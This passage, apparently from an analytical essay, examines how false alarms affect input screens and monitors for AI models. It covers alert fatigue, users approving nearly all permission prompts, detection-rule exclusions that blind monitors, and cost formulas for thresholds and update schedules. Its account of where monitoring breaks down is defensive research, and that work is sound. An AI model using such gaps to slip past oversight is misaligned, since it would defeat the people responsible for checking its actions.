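Only 0.01% of the alerts were associated with successful attacks. But at least 27% came from failed attacks, which an input screen would be right to flag. Another 49% were benign triggers, alerts that correctly matched a rule but had a legitimate explanation. The 0.01% figure therefore understates the monitor's accuracy.

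In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 52 volunteers, many of them students, sorted simulated login alarms. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% for the other. The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer, and a median of 33% of the alarms they escalated were real, compared with 80% in the other group.

Most of that difference in precision comes from the base rate. If the second group had made mistakes at the same rates as the first, its precision would have been about 40%, because it saw seven real alarms instead of 25. Both groups made the correct decision about 75% of the time.

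The study found no significant difference in the share of real alarms that people caught. The averages were 78% and 69%, and the sample was small enough that a moderate effect could have gone undetected. The paper also cites work by Sawyer and Hancock, who found that people missed more malicious emails when only 1% of the emails they judged were malicious. That rate is close to the one in the opening example, where 0.9% of flags were correct.

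Review time is easier to estimate. The second group spent 21.4 seconds on each alarm. At that speed, reviewing 10,090 flags a day would take about 60 hours, and reviewing 59,090 would take about 351 hours, or 44 people working eight-hour days. Real requests may take longer to judge than simple login records.

If the operator doesn't hire more reviewers, many flags will get no review. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, defines the uninvestigated rate as the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision. Before the shift, a team that could review 10,090 flags a day would see all 90 flagged attacks. After the shift, if it reviewed a random 10,090 of the 59,090 flags, it would see about 15 of the attacks, even if its members were as careful as before.

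### When people stop paying attention

Axelsson expected that a low share of correct alarms would lead security staff to ignore all alarms. Some evidence supports this concern, though it comes from systems other than input screens.

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 security practitioners, in which 14 agreed their tools frequently raised false alarms and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. It also describes the 2013 attack on the retailer Target, in which a detection tool found the attackers' malware and analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to a team in Minneapolis, which took no action. Target's staff had also turned off a feature that could have deleted the malware automatically. Distrust caused by earlier false alarms could plausibly explain both decisions, but the account doesn't establish that it did.

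Claude Code's permission requests give more direct evidence of how people respond to repeated warnings. Claude Code asks users for permission before it runs many commands, most of which are probably safe. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the requests and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off.

Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and the company used the results to promote an automatic alternative. Still, the size of the decline suggests that asking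 people to check everything can provide very little protection.

Staff can also stop a detector's false alarms by making it less sensitive. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. One rule alerts when an account deletes or disables certain important Windows tasks. Upgrades of the Defender antivirus program caused false alarms because they removed and re-added its tasks. In December 2022, a maintainer excluded all machine accounts from the rule, so it no longer covers anything those accounts do.

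Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times over the nine years and withdrew them 304 times. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimate that 86.7% of exclusions remain in force after three years. Of the exclusions based on a file's path, 64.1% apply to any program with the right filename, so an attacker needs no special access to use them.

An operator of an input screen could make the same mistake by exempting a tool or customer that causes many false alarms. There seem to be no published figures on how often this happens.

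### Users who get the false alarms

A false alarm can make a user spend a few seconds rewording a request, or it can make a whole agent task fail. Nobody seems to have measured the average loss, but appeals against other kinds of automated and human moderation provide some indirect evidence. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), online platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed through the platforms' own procedures.

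That figure is not an FPR, because people are more likely to appeal decisions they believe are wrong. It also leaves out mistakes that nobody appealed. A chatbot user might rephrase a blocked question or use another service, so a count of complaints could miss most false alarms.

There is better evidence that false alarms affect some users more than others. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the rolling-window probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests and 6.71% of benign security requests. HaloGuard's high false-positive rates in two language groups suggest a similar disparity between languages. People in these groups may also leave a service or lose trust in it more often, but this is conjecture.

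### Choosing a threshold from the two costs

To weigh false alarms against missed attacks, an operator can estimate the expected cost per day:

expected cost = B × FPR × c + A × (1 − TPR) × m

Here B is the number of benign inputs, A is the number of attacks, c is the cost of a false alarm and m is the cost of a missed attack.

The same costs determine what to do with a single input. If it has probability p of being an attack, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c and letting it through has an expected cost of p × m. Flagging is cheaper when:

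p > c / (c + m)

If a false alarm costs $0.10 and a missed attack costs $10,000, the screen should flag any input with more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being an attack. Screening could be worthwhile even if nearly all the flags were wrong.

The table shows how the best threshold depends on the cost of a miss, assuming that benign scores average 0 and attack scores average 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. The other numbers are the same as before.

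| Cost of a missed attack | Best threshold | FPR | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 3.15 | 0.08% | 20% |
| $10,000 | 2.00 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| $1 million | 0.85 | 20% | 0.08% |

The cost of a false alarm matters just as much. The tenth of traffic whose FPR rose to 5% might contain a tenth of the attacks. The screen would then stop nine attacks there each day, saving $90,000 if each miss costs $10,000. The 50,000 daily false alarms would cost $5,000 at $0.10 each, so screening this traffic would clearly be worthwhile. But if each false alarm costs a user $10 of lost work, they would cost $500,000, and the operator would do better to leave this traffic unscreened than to keep the old threshold.

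Kramár and colleagues made such a choice when they weighted the errors of their Gemini probes. They gave a weight of 50 to the FPR on ordinary benign traffic, 5 to the share of attacks missed and 2 to the FPR on benign security requests. They explain that attacks are very rare and that occasionally flagging a benign security request is acceptable.

These weights apply to rates, not to individual errors. One percentage point of FPR on ordinary traffic counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. In the opening example, those are 100,000 false alarms and ten missed attacks, so one missed attack counts as much as 10,000 false alarms. If there were 10,000 attacks a day instead of 100, one missed attack would count as much as 100 false alarms.

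The low weight on benign security requests is also hard to interpret, because weights of 2 and 50 would treat every false alarm equally if these requests were 4% as common as ordinary ones. The weight affected only the final test score, not the thresholds, because the data used to set the thresholds contained no benign security requests.

Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but changed it because the probes missed too many attacks. The table shows the effect on the rolling-window probe.

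| | Weight of 1 on misses | Weight of 5 on misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Benign security requests flagged | 2.01% | 6.71% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.71% | 8.58% |

With either weight, the probe flagged benign security requests nearly ten times as often as ordinary ones. The percentages imply a sample of about 149 security requests, so the 2.01% is only three flags and the ratio is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that a higher threshold can reduce false alarms for everyone without spreading them more evenly.

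### How often to update

Updating a screen costs money for labelling, training and testing, but false alarms accumulate if it is left unchanged. If the false positive rate rises steadily, a simple formula gives the interval between updates that minimizes average cost.

Let the FPR rise by g per day over N benign requests a day, let each false alarm cost c, and let each update cost K and return the FPR to its starting level. After t days, the extra false alarms cost N × c × g × t per day. Over an interval of T days they add up to N × c × g × T²/2, so the average daily cost, including the update, is:

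K/T + N × c × g × T/2

The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. Their sum is lowest when the two are equal, which gives:

T = √(2K / (N × c × g))

Suppose a system screens 10 million requests a day, each false alarm costs $0.10, the FPR rises by 0.001 percentage points a day (g = 0.00001), and each update costs $50,000. Updating every 100 days minimizes the average cost, which is then $1,000 a day, half for updates and half for extra false alarms. The FPR rises by 0.1 percentage points between updates.

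The operator doesn't need to know these numbers exactly. Updating every 50 days or every 200 days would cost $1,250 a day, only 25% more than the minimum. A large error in estimating the cost of a false alarm matters more. If each false alarm cost $10, the best interval would be 10 days, and if each cost a tenth of a cent, it would be 1,000 days.

The cost of an update, K, should include the risk that the update damages the screen, for example because attacks have contaminated the calibration data. If each update had a 2% chance of causing $5 million of harm, that would add $100,000 to K and lengthen the interval between updates to about 173 days.

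Attacks also change, which is a reason to update sooner. Suppose the share of missed attacks rises by 0.01 percentage points a day, with 100 attacks a day and a cost of $10,000 per miss. The daily cost of waiting then grows by $110 each day, $100 from missed attacks and $10 from the change in benign traffic, and the best interval between updates falls from 100 days to about 30.

The formula fails when traffic changes suddenly. The shift in the opening example adds 49,000 false alarms a day, which cost $4,900 a day at $0.10 each. If it happened ten days after an update, waiting for the next scheduled update would cost about $441,000. An immediate $50,000 update that removed the extra false alarms would pay for itself in just over ten days. A schedule is useful for slow drift, but the operator also needs to monitor for sudden changes and update early when the expected savings exceed the cost.

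### Where one missed attack could be catastrophic

An operator may reasonably accept many false alarms to stop one request that could help someone cause mass deaths. Anthropic's safety margin for Fable 5 follows this reasoning. In the threshold table, raising the cost of a miss from $10,000 to $1 million increases false alarms from about 230,000 to 2 million a day and catches about two more attacks. If either of those attacks could cause a disaster, the extra false alarms might be justified.

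However, the argument sets no obvious limit on false alarms. If a miss cost $1 billion, the same calculation would have the screen flag 81% of benign requests. The assumed cost of $0.10 per false alarm would then be unrealistic, because a service that blocked most requests would lose its users. The cost of a rare disaster is also so uncertain that an operator could justify almost any threshold by choosing a suitable estimate.

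A better response is often to keep the low threshold but make each false alarm less disruptive. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks an agent's actions in two stages. The first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of benign actions, and a second, more careful stage reduced this to 0.4%. When a false alarm remains, the agent gets a message and looks for another approach, so it usually loses only one retry. A separate probe screens tool outputs for planted instructions and adds a warning to suspicious text instead of removing it.

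The second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real examples. Escalation therefore doesn't remove the trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers, and an operator worried about a catastrophe would need to make the second stage cautious too, or send the most serious cases to people.

Rerouting a request to a weaker model is another alternative to blocking it, but users may object if they aren't told. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that Anthropic agreed to tell users when it rejects or downgrades their requests over national security concerns.

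An operator could also wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring them makes a detector useless. In a simple version for an input screen, the operator would act only when the screen flags a user for the second time.

A rule that acts on a user only after at least two flags in 100 requests could make the burden of false alarms less equal after a shift. If false alarms are independent, a user whose traffic hasn't changed and who has an FPR of 0.1% has about a 0.5% chance of getting at least two. For a user whose traffic has changed and who now has an FPR of 5%, the chance is about 96%.

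The expected-cost formula gives 50,000 false alarms the same cost whether they affect 50,000 people once each or 1,000 people 50 times each. An operator who cares about this can limit the FPR for each group as well as overall. In the opening example, raising the threshold to meet a 1% limit for the changed traffic would reduce its false alarms from 50,000 to 10,000 a day, but it would also lower detection there from 90% to about 73% if the scores follow bell curves of equal width. Sending the flagged requests from this traffic to a second classifier could avoid the need for a higher threshold.
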